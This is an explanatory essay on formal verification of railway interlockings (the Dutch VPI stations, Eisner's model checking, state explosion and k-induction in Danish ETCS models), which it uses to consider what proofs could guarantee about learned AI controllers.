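# What formally verified railway interlocking teaches about guaranteeing AI behaviour

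## How a railway interlocking works and what a proof about it says

A railway interlocking is the safety system that locks points and clears signals at a station or junction, so that two trains never get permission for conflicting movements. Points are the movable rails that send a train one way or the other (a "switch" in American English). The first interlockings, from 1843 on, were mechanical, with steel bars that stopped a signaller from pulling a lever that conflicted with another. Relay circuits could do the same job from 1929, and computers from 1978 (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*, 2026). Software made the rules easier to change but harder to check by eye, and around 1990 researchers began to check them by mathematical proof. Companies such as Alstom, Siemens and the Paris transport operator RATP now do so routinely.

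Some AI researchers want guarantees of the same form for systems that learn their behaviour from data. Judging how far the railway record supports that goal requires knowing what an interlocking does and what a proof about it establishes.

### One route, from request to release

A train cannot steer and needs a long distance to stop, and its driver can see each signal only from a short distance. The railway must therefore decide where a train may go before it gets there. Signals beside the track show the driver whether to proceed or stop. Track detection shows whether a train is on a given section. One common kind passes a current through the rails, and a train's wheels short-circuit it. Another counts axles as they enter and leave the section. A route is a stretch of track from one signal to the next that the interlocking reserves for one train.

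*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) uses a small layout as an example. Signal 21 stands in front of points 21. A train runs along track 1 to signal 31 if the points lie to the right, or along track 2 to signal 33 if they lie to the left.

Suppose the signaller requests the route from signal 21 to signal 31. The interlocking checks that the track is clear and that no other locked route shares any part of it. (The route to signal 33 would, because both run over points 21.) It then drives the points to the right and waits for a detector to confirm their position. Next it locks the route, after which it rejects every command to move those points and every request for a conflicting route. Signal 21 turns green only once the route is locked. The train passes the signal, which returns to red behind it, and runs over the points onto track 1. Once the train has passed, the interlocking releases the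 track for others. A signaller may also cancel a route while a train is approaching. The signal goes to red at once, but the route stays locked until the train has had time to stop.

Eriksson summarises the purpose of an interlocking in four conditions for showing a "proceed" signal. The interlocking must have locked the route ahead, all points in the route must lie the right way, no train may occupy it, and no other locked route may overlap it. These conditions are meant to prevent collision and derailment, which *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) treats as the two dangers that every signalling system exists to prevent. A green signal into an occupied route can cause a collision, and points that move under a train can derail it.

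If the interlocking cannot establish all four conditions, it keeps the signal at red. Designers build the equipment around the fact that a stopped train is a safe state, one the system can always fall back to without harm. In Eriksson's example, the input for a track section is true when the section is free, so if the input goes dead, the interlocking treats the section as occupied.

### Generic software and site data

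Almost every station has a different track plan, but the rules of safe signalling vary little within a country, so manufacturers write the interlocking program once and configure it for each station. The European standard for railway software, EN 50716 (*Railway Applications*, published in 2023 by CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards), calls a program generic software if it serves many installations "purely by the provision of application-specific data". These site data are often a table listing, for each route, the track sections that must be clear, the position of each set of points, and the conflicting routes.

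Program and data are not always clearly distinct. Solid State Interlocking, a British design of the 1980s, combines a core program common to all sites with "geographic data" specific to each site. This data looks so much like an ordinary program that Iliasov and colleagues call it one. The interlocking executes it in an endless loop, reading the state of track, points and signals, computing its responses, and sending out commands.

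An error in either the generic program or a station's table can cause a fatal accident. If the program did not check for an occupied track, every station running it could clear a signal that sends a train into the back of a standing one. If the program is correct but the table for one route at one station omits a set of points, the program will lock everything the table lists and clear the signal, but it could still move the omitted points while a train runs over them. Testing the generic program cannot reveal that error, because it exists only in that station's table. Ter Beek and colleagues note that an omission or inconsistency in configuration data can generally make a system unsafe even when its software is correct.

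This split leaves a choice about what to prove. A proof about the program together with one station's data covers errors in both, but only for that station. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (2015) describes work of this kind, in which a model was generated automatically from an interlocking's application data and checked against 137 properties to find mistakes in the data. The alternative is to try to prove the generic logic correct for every station it may ever control. Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi tried this for the Italian network company RFI in *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic* (2024), after the size of the model had caused difficulties in verifying the code for single configured stations. With a generic proof, somebody must still check that each station's data meet the conditions the proof assumes.

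### States, invariants and counterexamples

A proof needs a mathematical model of the system. In this model, a state is the values of all the system's variables at one moment. An interlocking with *n* true/false variables has 2ⁿ conceivable states, and this exponential growth, called state explosion, makes it infeasible to check every state for a large station. Most of these states never occur. The reachable states are those the system can get to from its starting state by following its own rules. An invariant is a property that holds in every reachable state, and a safety requirement on an interlocking is typically a property that engineers want to be an invariant.

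Eriksson writes the requirement for signals as a single formula. With ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", it reads:

for every signal *s*: proceed(*s*) → there is a route *r* such that entry(*s*, *r*) ∧ safe(*r*)

Here entry(*s*, *r*) means that signal *s* controls the way into route *r*, and safe(*r*) bundles the four conditions. The formula mentions no particular station. The track plan enters separately, as a list of which track belongs to which route. The interlocking itself is a third set of formulas. Leaving out the terms that guard against routes from a neighbouring signal, number 22, the one for signal 21 is:

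green21 = lock21 ∧ ¬lock32 ∧ ¬lock34 ∧ tc21 ∧ [(left21 ∧ tc2) ∨ (right21 ∧ tc1)]

Signal 21 is green when a route from it is locked, no route from signal 32 or 34 is locked, no train stands on the points, and either the points lie left and track 2 is free, or they lie right and track 1 is free.

To check the interlocking, Eriksson uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for true/false values that make a formula true. He gives it the formula "the interlocking behaves as designed, and the track plan is as described, and the requirement is false". If the solver shows that no values fit, this proves that the interlocking cannot break the requirement as long as it behaves as designed and the track plan is accurate. Eriksson then plants a fault by deleting tc1 from the formula for signal 21. Now the solver finds values that fit: the signal is green, the points lie right, and tc1 is false, which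 means that a train stands on track 1. A concrete state or run that violates a property, like this one, is called a counterexample. Here it shows that the check on tc1 is missing. In real projects a counterexample may contain thousands or even millions of variables, most of them irrelevant to the fault, and Eriksson's paper is mainly about how to extract an explanation from them.

An interlocking that held the signal at red for ever would also meet the requirement, as Eriksson notes, but it would be useless. Safety properties only forbid bad events, so proving them doesn't show that a train which enters a route will eventually leave it. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* left that property for later because it takes more effort to verify.

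### A proof with three variables

Eriksson's check concerns one moment at a time. Many railway properties depend on what happens from one step to the next, and proofs about steps have a peculiarity that a very small model can show. Take one route over one set of points, and three true/false variables:

- A: the route is set.
- L: the lock on the points is on.
- P: the points lie for the route.

The system starts idle, with all three variables false. Three actions can change them. Setting the route makes A, L and P all true (a real interlocking does this in stages). Releasing the route makes A and L false and leaves the points where they are. Moving the points flips P, and the interlocking allows this only when L is false.

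The safety property is "A implies P": if the route is set, the points lie for it. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. The eight conceivable states are these:

| A | L | P | Reachable from the idle start | A implies P | A implies L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | false | yes | true | true |
| false | false | true | yes | true | true |
| false | true | false | no | true | true |
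| false | true | true | no | true | true |
| true | false | false | no | false | false |
| true | false | true | no | true | false |
| true | true | false | no | false | true |
| true | true | true | yes | true | true |

From the idle start, the points can move, which leads to the second row. Setting the route then leads to the last row, and releasing it leads back to the second. Nothing else can happen, so only three states are reachable. "A implies P" is true in all three, so listing the states has proved that it is an invariant.

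An interlocking with hundreds of variables has too many states to list, so engineers use induction. They show that a property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it. Such a property is called an inductive invariant, and it must hold in every reachable state. Engineers divide the work into proof obligations, each a single logical statement such as "if the property holds and the points then move, it still holds".

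"A implies P" fails this obligation. In the sixth row, A and P are true and L is false. The property holds there, but the lock is off, so the points may move, and after the move the route is set with the points lying the wrong way. The real system can never be in the sixth row, but the inductive step doesn't exclude that row, because it assumes only that "A implies P" holds before the step. A tool would therefore report a violation that the real system cannot exhibit, which is called a false alarm.

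The proof works if we add the property "A implies L", that a set route always has its lock on, and check it together with the original property. Both hold at the start, where A is false. After the route is set, all three variables are true, so both hold. After a release, A is false, so both hold again. The points move only when L is false, and "A implies L" means that A must then be false as well. Moving the points does not change A, so both properties still hold, which completes the proof. The two properties hold together in five of the eight states, two more than the system can reach. This is not a problem, because an inductive invariant may include unreachable states as long as no step leads from a state where it holds to one where it doesn't.

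Cimatti and colleagues met the same difficulty in a model with any number of routes and tracks. Their safety property was that two routes sharing a track are never active together. A route can become active only when all its tracks are free, and it then locks them. The property is true, but the inductive step fails because the property alone does not exclude a state in which one route is active while its track counts as free. A second route over that track could then become active. The proof also needed the property that no active route uses a free track, which a tool found in less than a second. However, the model was much simpler than RFI's actual logic, and the researchers had chosen the relevant variables by hand.

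Much of the work in this field is finding such helper properties, and the two main families of methods approach it differently. Model checking automatically searches a system's possible behaviour for a violation of a stated property. It needs little human guidance and produces a counterexample when the property fails, but in its plain form it must cover every reachable state. Theorem proving derives the property from the model by rules of logic, as in the argument just given about the points. It can handle systems of unlimited size, but a person often has to supply the helper properties and steer the proof.

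Many current tools mix the two. One mixture, *k*-induction, assumes that the property held in several successive states rather than just one. Two states are enough in the three-variable model. The sixth row, which caused the false alarm, can be reached directly only from the fifth, where "A implies P" is already false. No two successive states that satisfy the property can therefore end in the sixth row, so the false alarm disappears without a helper property.

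### The place of proof in the railway standards

European standards grade railway software by how much harm its failure could do. The scale runs from Basic Integrity through safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4, and interlockings belong at SIL 4. EN 50128, first issued in 2001 and revised in 2011, was for a long time the standard for signalling software. EN 50716 replaced it in 2023 and also covers software on board trains. CENELEC gave national bodies until 30 October 2026 to withdraw the older rules.

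Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods (mathematically rigorous specification and proof) "mandatory" for the highest safety integrity levels (SILs) in one passage and strongly recommended in another. The tables in the CENELEC standard EN 50716 support the weaker wording. According to MathWorks, a vendor of modelling software, they grade formal methods as "highly recommended" for modelling at SIL 1 to 4, whereas EN 50128 did so only at SIL 3 and 4. A developer who does not use a highly recommended technique must record the reasons for using an alternative. For modelling, any one highly recommended technique is enough, and the list also includes plain decision tables and sequence diagrams.

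CENELEC highly recommends proof of the finished software components at SIL 3 and 4. Both combinations of techniques that it approves in advance at those levels also include running tests, alongside either proof or a more conventional analysis of the code. An assessor may accept other combinations, and some projects have relied more heavily on proof. Ter Beek and colleagues report that the developers of the train protection software for Paris metro line 14 ran no unit tests on its safety-critical components. They relied on proof instead and tested only the assembled system. At SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC also highly recommends formal proof that site data are correct, but neither of its approved combinations for data includes it.

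CENELEC also concedes in its introduction that nobody knows how to prove safety software of any real complexity free of faults, particularly faults of specification and design. This is consistent with the document's recommendation of proof, because a proof shows only that a model has a stated property. It cannot show whether somebody forgot to state a property or built a model that differs from the equipment.

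### Controllers that nobody wrote

Everything so far assumes that people wrote the rules. A learned controller is one whose behaviour, or part of it, comes from training on data instead. It is usually a neural network, which takes in numbers such as sensor readings or camera pixels, multiplies them by numerical weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats this over many layers until the last one yields an action. Training adjusts the weights until the actions score well on examples. The network contains no written rules, so if it cleared a signal into an occupied track, an engineer could not find a missing term and put it back, as one could with a solver's help after Eriksson deleted tc1.

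CENELEC grades machine learning "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4, so anyone who uses it must justify the choice in writing. One reason is that training data probably leave out some situations that will occur. Another is that nobody can trace a requirement to a particular part of a trained network. A draft amendment, announced in *Railway Applications* (2026) by the Estonian standards body EVS, would clarify these provisions without changing the technical requirements. CENELEC also holds that the structure of trained software cannot be analysed at all, which is too strong a claim for small networks. A trained network is a definite mathematical function, so one can ask Eriksson's question about it: does any input produce an output that breaks the requirement?

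An answer to that question would have the same limits as a railway proof. Both hold for a model and depend on environment assumptions, which are statements about trains, drivers, wiring or sensors that the proof takes for granted. In the three-variable example, P is a value in a computer's memory, and the proof assumes that it matches the position of the rails. Iliasov and colleagues verify only the middle stage of the interlocking's loop, the computation of responses, and leave the input and output hardware and the wiring to separate safety arguments. They also point out that drivers occasionally misjudge their braking and pass a red signal. Calling a controller "verified", whether engineers wrote it or trained it, is therefore not very informative without saying exactly what was proved, about what model, and under which assumptions.

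## Two Dutch stations in the 1990s: safety proved with propositional logic

One of the early proofs about a working station concerned Hoorn-Kersenboogerd, north of Amsterdam. *The safety guaranteeing system at station Hoorn-Kersenboogerd* (Groote, van Vlijmen and Koorn, 1995) divides the station's control system into three layers. The top layer helps an operator schedule trains, and the bottom layer is the hardware that monitors and changes the state of the railway. The middle layer is a computer, the Vital Processor Interlocking (VPI), which mainly checks whether the hardware can safely carry out the operator's commands. ("Vital" is railway jargon for equipment on which safety depends.) The researchers translated the VPI's program and its safety requirements into propositional logic, the logic of true/false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and used an automatic prover to test the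 formulas.

### A program that runs once a second

The VPI came from an American company, General Railway Signal. *Fail-Safe Microprocessor Interlocking*, by Rutherford, one of the company's engineers, describes it as a processor for true/false expressions. Like Solid State Interlocking, it runs in an endless loop. Once a second, it works through a list of expressions.

Each expression assigns a value to one variable. If an expression uses a variable assigned earlier in the list, the computer takes the new value. Otherwise it takes the value from the previous cycle. A variable can therefore keep itself true from one cycle to the next, as a relay can hold itself on. Assignments may also have a time delay. With a delay of two seconds, a variable becomes true only if its condition is true now and was true in each of the previous two cycles.

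Rutherford requires the list of expressions to be "primordially safe", which means that the interlocking will operate safely if the computer evaluates them correctly. General Railway Signal used hardware and self-checks to ensure correct evaluation. The computer holds every value in two different encodings, which must agree before it can give a "proceed" output. Every 50 milliseconds it must also produce a fresh set of check words, or a relay opens and cuts the power to the outputs. These measures don't catch errors in the expressions, which differ from station to station. The Dutch researchers set out to check the expressions by proof.

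### The Little Yard as one formula

Groote and colleagues illustrated the method with a toy program called the Little Yard, which Eisner reprints in *Using Symbolic Model Checking to Verify the Railway Stations of Hoorn-Kersenboogerd* (1999). The program's variable names suggest one set of points with a normal position (Pn) and a reverse position (Pr), three signals (A, B and C), and commands from an operator. An input, I, must be true before any signal can clear, so it may report whether the track is free.

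To turn the program into logic, let a plain letter stand for a value in the previous cycle and a primed letter for a value in the current one. Each assignment then becomes a statement that two things are equivalent (↔). With one redundant term dropped, the seven statements are:

- E′ ↔ (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) ∨ (B ∧ C)
- P′ ↔ I′ ∧ I
- Pr′ ↔ ¬A ∧ ¬B ∧ ¬C ∧ Cmdr′
- Pn′ ↔ ¬Pr′
- A′ ↔ CmdA′ ∧ ¬CmdB′ ∧ ¬CmdC′ ∧ ¬E′ ∧ P′ ∧ Pn′
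- B′ ↔ CmdB′ ∧ ¬CmdA′ ∧ ¬CmdC′ ∧ ¬E′ ∧ P′ ∧ Pr′
- C′ ↔ CmdC′ ∧ ¬CmdA′ ∧ ¬CmdB′ ∧ ¬E′ ∧ P′ ∧ Pn′

E records an error if two signals were on at once. The second line is a one-second timer. The third allows the reverse position only if no signal was on. The signal lines come last, so they use the values of E, P, Pr and Pn that the computer has just calculated.

Joining these seven statements with "and" gives one formula, Φ, which describes one run of the program. (*Formal Verification of Ladder Logic* (Kanso, 2008) gives essentially the same method for Westinghouse interlockings.) A safety requirement is another formula, φ. The program meets the requirement if Φ → φ is a tautology, a formula that is true whatever values its variables take.

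Suppose the requirement is that A and B are never on together, written ¬(A′ ∧ B′). If it failed, A′ and B′ would both be true. The fifth line would then make CmdB′ false, and the sixth would make it true. This is a contradiction, so the requirement holds.

The prover used at Hoorn works similarly. It implements a method by the Swedish logician Gunnar Stålmarck, which assumes that a formula is false and applies simple rules to derive consequences until it reaches a contradiction. If the derivation stalls, the method picks a variable, works out what follows if it is true and if it is false, and keeps the conclusions common to both cases. In *The propositional formula checker HeerHugo*, Groote and Warners (1999) describe their own prover, built around this branch/merge rule. They interpret the algorithm as a breadth-first search, which tries many single assumptions before combining them.

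Rules about movement involve two cycles. For example, if signal B is on and the points are in reverse in one cycle, the points should stay in reverse in the next: (B ∧ Pr) → Pr′. The Little Yard as printed breaks this rule, if Pr and Pn are the commands that drive the points. Suppose the track has been free for two cycles and no signal is on. The operator commands the reverse position and signal B, and both come on. The operator's commands stay the same in the next cycle, but because B was on, the third line makes Pr′ false and the fourth makes Pn′ true. The points start moving back to normal one second after a driver saw B clear. A prover would return these values as a counterexample.

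### The criteria for Hoorn

Fokkink (1996), in *Safety Criteria For The Vital Processor Interlocking At Hoorn-Kersenboogerd*, formulated several classes of criteria against collisions and derailments, and checked instances of them for the station with Stålmarck's prover. He stated them in terms of behaviour that an observer could see. Groote, in *ERTMS en softwareveiligheid* (2014), a set of lecture slides, lists four requirements from this work:

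- **Opposing signals.** Two signals that face each other never both show green or yellow. The rule that A and B are never on together has the same form.
- **Occupied track.** A signal that leads to an occupied track never shows green. In the Little Yard this becomes A′ → P′, which follows at once from the fifth line.
- **Points.** Points cannot move when a train is allowed to pass over them. The Little Yard breaks this one.
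- **Signal sequence.** A green signal is never followed by a red one. A driver at full speed needs a yellow signal first in order to brake in time. The Little Yard is too simple to have a version of this rule.

At a real station, each rule yields many formulas, one for each pair of signals or set of points. For example, one formula that Eisner reprints links whether signal 68 is red to whether signal 74 is red now and was red a second earlier.

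Groote and colleagues also found larger yards fairly straightforward to verify. The program for Heerhugowaard, another station north of Amsterdam, had about 2,000 lines and, by Groote's figure, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states. That is too many to list, but he reports that a prover needs only a few seconds to check properties of this kind.

### A second check with a different method

Eisner, a researcher at IBM in Haifa, re-examined both stations in 1999. Stålmarck and a colleague had suggested that Stålmarck's method might also suit computer chips, partly because railway programs closely resemble hardware. Eisner did the reverse and applied a chip-verification tool, RuleBase, to the railway programs. RuleBase performs symbolic model checking, which represents sets of states by formulas instead of listing them one by one. After the tool removed variables that did not matter, about 200 remained at Hoorn and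 600 at Heerhugowaard.

She tested 47 formulas for Hoorn and 4 for Heerhugowaard, first in all conceivable states and then in the reachable states only. She also repeated the check of all states with the help of some simple invariants, which she had proved separately. Her results, with run times in seconds, were as follows:

| Group of formulas | Variables | All states | Reachable states only | All states, with invariants | Result |
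|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hoorn* | | | | | |
| spoor1 | 209 | 64 | 766 | 5 | contains a false formula |
| spoor2, 3 and 4 (each) | 209 | 1 | 1 | 1 | true |
| page6 | 209 | 28 | 37 | 1 | true |
| page7 | 215 | 468 | 574 | 152 | contains a false formula |
| page8 | 215 | 114 | 112 | 28 | true |
| page9 | 215 | 121 | 88 | 28 | true |
| page10 | 215 | 115 | 70 | 29 | true |
| page11 | 215 | 423 | 42,316 | 37 | true, but not in all states |
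| page12 | 215 | 74 | 33 | 22 | true |
| page13 | 215 | 75 | 33 | 21 | true |
| page14 | 209 | 28 | 37 | 1 | true |
| *Heerhugowaard* | | | | | |
| hh2 | 594 | 522 | out of memory | 778 | false |
| hh3 | 594 | 337 | 280 | 263 | true |
| hh4 | 594 | 416 | 287 | 268 | true |
| hh5 | 588 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | false |

So 11 of the 13 groups at Hoorn held for the station as it really runs, and two did not. Eisner had deliberately included formulas already known to be false. She does not say whether those formulas revealed dangerous faults or were stricter than safety requires.

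In one surprising result, RuleBase found a formula in the group page7 to be false, although Fokkink had found it to be true. The Dutch researchers then ran the current version of their own tool, which also found it false. The engineering firm Holland RailConsult, which owned the models, was still investigating when Eisner published. She concluded that safety-critical systems need at least two independent methods of formal verification. A "proved" verdict also depends on the software that produced it and on the translation of the program into logic.

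### Why true properties were easy to check

At Heerhugowaard the tool checked some formulas in minutes but ran out of memory on others, although the reduced model was the same. Eisner traced the difference to the way the tool searches. For a property of the form "if *a* holds now, *b* holds in the next cycle", the tool first computes the bad states, those in which *a* holds and *b* can fail in the next cycle. If there are none, the property is true and the search ends after one step backwards. Otherwise the tool has to find out whether the system can reach a bad state. It computes the states that lead to one in one step, then in two, and so on, until it meets a starting state or finds no new states. State explosion occurs in this second stage.

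Most of the true formulas had no bad states. Eisner calls this robustness. A system is robust with respect to a property if, when the property holds in all the reachable states, it also holds in all the others. The Little Yard is robust for the rule that A and B are never on together. The proof used only primed letters, so the rule holds whatever values the computer had stored from the previous cycle, including combinations that never occur. The three-variable model of a route and its lock is not robust for "A implies P", which fails in two unreachable states.

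Eisner found the stations robust for 47 of the 51 formulas, but her definition counts every false formula as robust by default. The table shows at least four false formulas, so at most 43 were true in every conceivable state. The four formulas that were not robust all belonged to page11. RuleBase took almost twelve hours to establish that the station could never reach the bad states, but 37 seconds when four simple invariants ruled those states out.

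The original proofs had also relied on robustness. Fokkink told Eisner that the Dutch teams had analysed only as many cycles as each formula mentions, without following the program from its starting state. She calculated that following it from the start at Heerhugowaard was probably beyond Stålmarck's method, which breaks a formula into small pieces called triples. The station's program needs 4,789 triples per cycle, and one of the violations she found there takes 124 cycles to develop from the start, so the formula would need 593,836. The largest formula that anyone had reported solving with the method had 350,000.

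This shortcut is sound when it finds a property true, since a property that holds in all states holds in the reachable ones. But a failed check may be a false alarm, because the violation may occur only in unreachable states. To deal with this in a real Westinghouse program of 599 variables, Kanso excluded impossible inputs, such as a three-way switch in two positions at once, and added helper properties.

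### Locality and the search for counterexamples

An engineer who learns that a property is false will want to see how the violation happens. Eisner's first method is to declare every state a starting state. The counterexample is then very short, with only two states for a property about one step. She calls it "bogus" because the station may never be able to reach the first state. It does prove that the program is not robust, which may be all an engineer needs to know if the program was meant to be robust.

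Her second method finds an actual run from the initial state. It depends on what she calls locality, meaning that if a formula is false, it has a counterexample in which most inputs never change. Every counterexample she generated was of this kind. She thought this natural for a railway, since a signal in Istanbul should not affect whether trains collide in Amsterdam.

Eisner chose which inputs to fix by trial and error. She fixed half of them at "false", which let the tool shrink the model, and ran the check again. If the tool soon reported the property true, she had probably fixed an input that the violation needs, so she freed some. If the run took long, the violation was still possible, and she fixed more. For hh2, seven rounds cut the model from 594 variables to 189, and the tool produced a counterexample in 2,370 seconds. For hh5, which had run out of memory in every mode, ten rounds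 cut the model from 588 variables to 165, and the run took 51 seconds.

The longest real counterexamples had 124 cycles at Heerhugowaard and 126 at Hoorn. At one cycle per second, each takes about two minutes of operation and requires the right inputs at the right moments, so a tester could easily miss it.

### Proofs made cheap by design

In the Little Yard, the line for each signal checks its conditions again in every cycle instead of relying on an earlier check, so the proof about A and B needed only two lines and no information about earlier cycles. The real programs seem to have worked in much the same way, probably because they drew on older relay designs. Rutherford advertised the VPI as a way to reuse relay designs that railways had standardised over 50 years of safe operation. The proofs were easy because engineers had already made the logic safe piece by piece, and the prover mostly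 had to confirm it.

The evidence for this comes from two stations in one country with the same type of equipment, and larger layouts later needed other methods. Although the proofs took little effort, they did not quickly replace older practice. According to *VPI Simulation Environment* (2002), Dutch engineers still checked VPI programs by reading the code and running tests. When the growing number of tests became a bottleneck, they automated the tests.

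Eisner's main warning was that chips dominated by control logic are usually not robust, so success on railway programs is little evidence of how well Stålmarck's method would work on them. She estimated that the violations her group saw in its own chips would need formulas well beyond 350,000 triples, though she called her results inconclusive. Solvers can now handle much larger formulas, as the size of Eriksson's counterexamples suggests, but her point about structure does not depend on solver speed. Two systems with the same number of variables can differ enormously in how hard they are to verify. The Dutch stations were easy because people had built them in a particular way, which training a neural network does not aim for.

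## The Danish main-line interlockings and the limit on the number of states

Most of the Dutch formulas held in every conceivable state, so the prover never had to work out which states a station could reach. That shortcut fails once a model contains moving trains. In many conceivable states of such a model, two trains face each other with only open signals between them. They have not collided yet but may do so in the next step, so the proof has to show that the station never reaches such a state.

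State explosion matters most here. Each added true/false variable doubles the number of conceivable states, so ten variables give 1,024, twenty give about a million, and thirty about a billion. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need about 40 trillion years to check all the states for 100 variables.

### Where general-purpose tools stopped

By 2010 researchers knew that model checkers could not handle large interlockings, but few had published figures on the size at which they failed. *Model Checking Interlocking Control Tables* (Ferrari, Magnani and colleagues, 2011) measured this limit for two widely used tools, NuSMV and SPIN. NuSMV is a symbolic model checker, like Eisner's, and stores sets of states as compact diagrams, while SPIN visits states one at a time.

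The team used artificial control tables instead of real stations. A control table states the conditions under which an interlocking may set a route, move points or clear a signal, and engineers can turn it into equations like those of the Dutch programs. *Testing and Verification Methods for Safety Critical Systems*, a thesis by team member Grasso, describes the program that generated the tables. The program filled them with random entries and wrote the same tables in the languages of both tools. The researchers measured size by the number of equations that depend on one another and the number of inputs.

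The team chose properties it knew to be true. A tool can stop at the first counterexample to a false property, but it may have to cover every reachable state to confirm a true one, though Eisner's backward search often avoided this. The team tested at least three tables of each kind and counted a size as out of reach for a tool that failed on any of them. A tool failed if it ran out of the computer's 4 GB of memory or gave no answer within 36 hours.

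NuSMV could handle about 70 equations when there was one input for every five or ten equations, and 60 to 65 when there was one for every two. SPIN could handle about 80 equations with 20 inputs. A setting that saves memory but takes longer raised this to about 100 equations with 60 inputs. A medium-sized interlocking has hundreds of equations, so Ferrari and colleagues concluded that general-purpose model checkers could handle only small interlockings.

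These figures may be pessimistic for real stations, because random tables lack the regularity that made the Dutch programs easy. In about 700 further tests, Grasso found that the number of reachable states fell as the equations became longer and more interdependent, and so more realistic. A real station may also divide into parts that a tool can check separately. But if a tool stores states one at a time, doubling the computer's memory makes room for only about one more variable.

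### How far a better ordering moves the limit

Winter had met the same limit in Australia. In *Modelling Large Railway Interlockings and Model Checking Small Ones* (2002), Winter and Robinson could at first check only very small layouts for the operator Queensland Rail. Ten years later, in *Optimising Ordering Strategies for Symbolic Model Checking of Railway Interlockings*, Winter objected that Ferrari and colleagues had ignored how much tuning can improve a symbolic model checker.

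NuSMV's diagrams test one variable after another, and their size depends heavily on the order. Suppose a diagram has to record that a₁ equals b₁, a₂ equals b₂, and so on for 20 pairs. If the order is a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on, the diagram needs only about 60 nodes, because each pair is complete before the next begins. If all the a's come first, the diagram needs a separate branch for every combination of their values, or more than a million branches.

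Winter took her order from the track plan. She read the layout from left to right and kept the variables for neighbouring points, signals and routes together. She also chose the order in which NuSMV applies the rules for changing the variables, and how it groups those rules. Her tests on three real layouts gave these times in seconds:

| Settings | Small layout (12 routes) | Medium layout (29 routes) | Large layout (41 routes) |
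|---|---|---|---|
| NuSMV defaults | 4,081 | 9,620 | no result |
| Winter's order of variables | 651 | 734 | no result |
| The same, plus her order of rules | 124 | 321 | 68,872 |
| The same, plus her grouping of rules | 61 | 152 | 33,641 |

Tuning made NuSMV more than 60 times faster on the small and medium layouts and made it possible to check the large one. But the large layout took about 200 times as long as the medium one, with only 12 more routes, so better ordering raises the limit on the number of states but doesn't remove it.

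The model was also simpler than a real interlocking. It left out approach locking, which keeps a cancelled route locked while a train approaches. A separate tool checked the table entries for approach locking. The model contained at most two trains, which always stopped at red signals. Winter argues that two trains are enough to reveal any collision, because they can appear in every combination of places and more trains would only restrict their movements.

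### The Danish model

Denmark planned to replace all the interlockings on its rail network between 2009 and 2021 with ones for the European Train Control System (ETCS) Level 2. In this system, marker boards show where a route begins and ends. The interlocking opens or closes a "virtual signal" at each board by sending a radio message to the train, so no coloured lights are needed beside the track. An onboard computer applies the emergency brake if the train goes further than it is allowed to. *Formal Modelling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release* (Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2017) presents a method for formally verifying these interlockings and applies it to the first regional line due to receive them, which runs 55 kilometres from Roskilde to Næstved and has eight stations.

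The Danish interlockings release a route piece by piece behind the train, a method engineers call sequential release. When a train enters a station over a set of points and continues along a long stretch of track, the interlocking frees the points for a second train as soon as the first has left them. Otherwise the points would stay locked until the first train had finished with the whole route. Sequential release lets more trains pass through the station, but it makes the proof harder because the model has to follow the state of each track section separately, and the interlocking may set a route while a train still occupies part of a conflicting one.

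The method starts from a track layout and an interlocking table. In one of the example layouts, the row for route 1a lists three track sections that must be clear, two sets of points with their required positions, three signals that must be closed and nine conflicting routes. An engineer can write the table by hand or let a program derive it from the layout. A checker then compares the table with the layout. If the row for route 1a omitted route 7 from its conflicts, the checker would report that both routes use sections t10 and t11. Once the layout and table pass this check, the software generates a model of the station by filling in a generic description of Danish interlockings. It generates the safety properties in the same way.

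The model represents trains by giving each plain track section a three-digit binary number for each direction of travel, rather than by listing the trains. The first digit is 1 if the head of a train is in the section, the second if the tail is, and the third if the section is occupied. A section that contains a whole train has the number 111, and a section with a train extending beyond both ends has 001. When a head enters a section, the model flips the first and third digits. When the tail follows, it flips the second. This encoding can describe any number of trains of any length, so Vu and colleagues did not have to argue that two trains are enough.

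Let *u* and *d* be a section's numbers for the two directions. The safety property says that none of the following ever happens:

- **Head-on collision:** *u* × *d* > 0, which means that trains occupy the section in both directions.
- **Rear-end collision:** *u* > 0 although its third digit is 0, or the same for *d*. If a train stands in a section at 111 and another enters behind it, the two flips give 010. The section then holds a tail but counts as unoccupied, which happens only after a collision.
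- **Derailment:** a train comes onto points from a track for which they do not lie, or is on them while they are moving.

The property is stricter than necessary because two trains in the same section count as a collision even if there is room for both.

The model lets anyone request any route at any time, which covers more cases than real traffic would produce. Its other assumptions are less cautious. Trains obey closed signals and never reverse or split, and train detection never fails. Vu and colleagues justify these assumptions by citing the trains' on-board computers and the reliability of modern axle counters. The model also has no clock. It assumes that the interlocking always finishes reacting before the points move, and that the points finish moving before any train does. This order reflects the usual speeds of these events and keeps the model small, but it means the proof could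 miss a fault that opened a signal while the points were still moving.

### Induction over *k* steps

Vu and colleagues used *k*-induction, which extends the inductive proof shown earlier for a route and its lock. Call the safety property φ and choose a number *k*. The proof has two parts:

1. **Start.** Show that φ holds in the first *k* states of every run from the starting state.
2. **Step.** Take any *k* successive states in which φ holds, whether or not the system can reach them. Show that φ also holds in whatever state comes next.

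The start covers states 1 to *k*. The step then covers state *k* + 1, because φ holds in the *k* states before it. Applying the step again to states 2 to *k* + 1 covers state *k* + 2, and so on for ever. As a formula, the step is:

steps(s₁, …, sₖ₊₁) ∧ φ(s₁) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₖ) → φ(sₖ₊₁)

Here steps(s₁, …, sₖ₊₁) means that each state follows from the one before it and that no state occurs twice. A solver searches for values that make the left side true and the right side false. If there are none, the step is proved. Otherwise, the values it finds correspond to either a real violation or a false alarm.

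With *k* = 1 this is ordinary induction. A larger *k* excludes more false alarms, as *k* = 2 did for the route and its lock, but each additional state adds another copy of every variable to the formula. On the Danish models, the running time rose so steeply with *k* that the method became impractical even for small networks.

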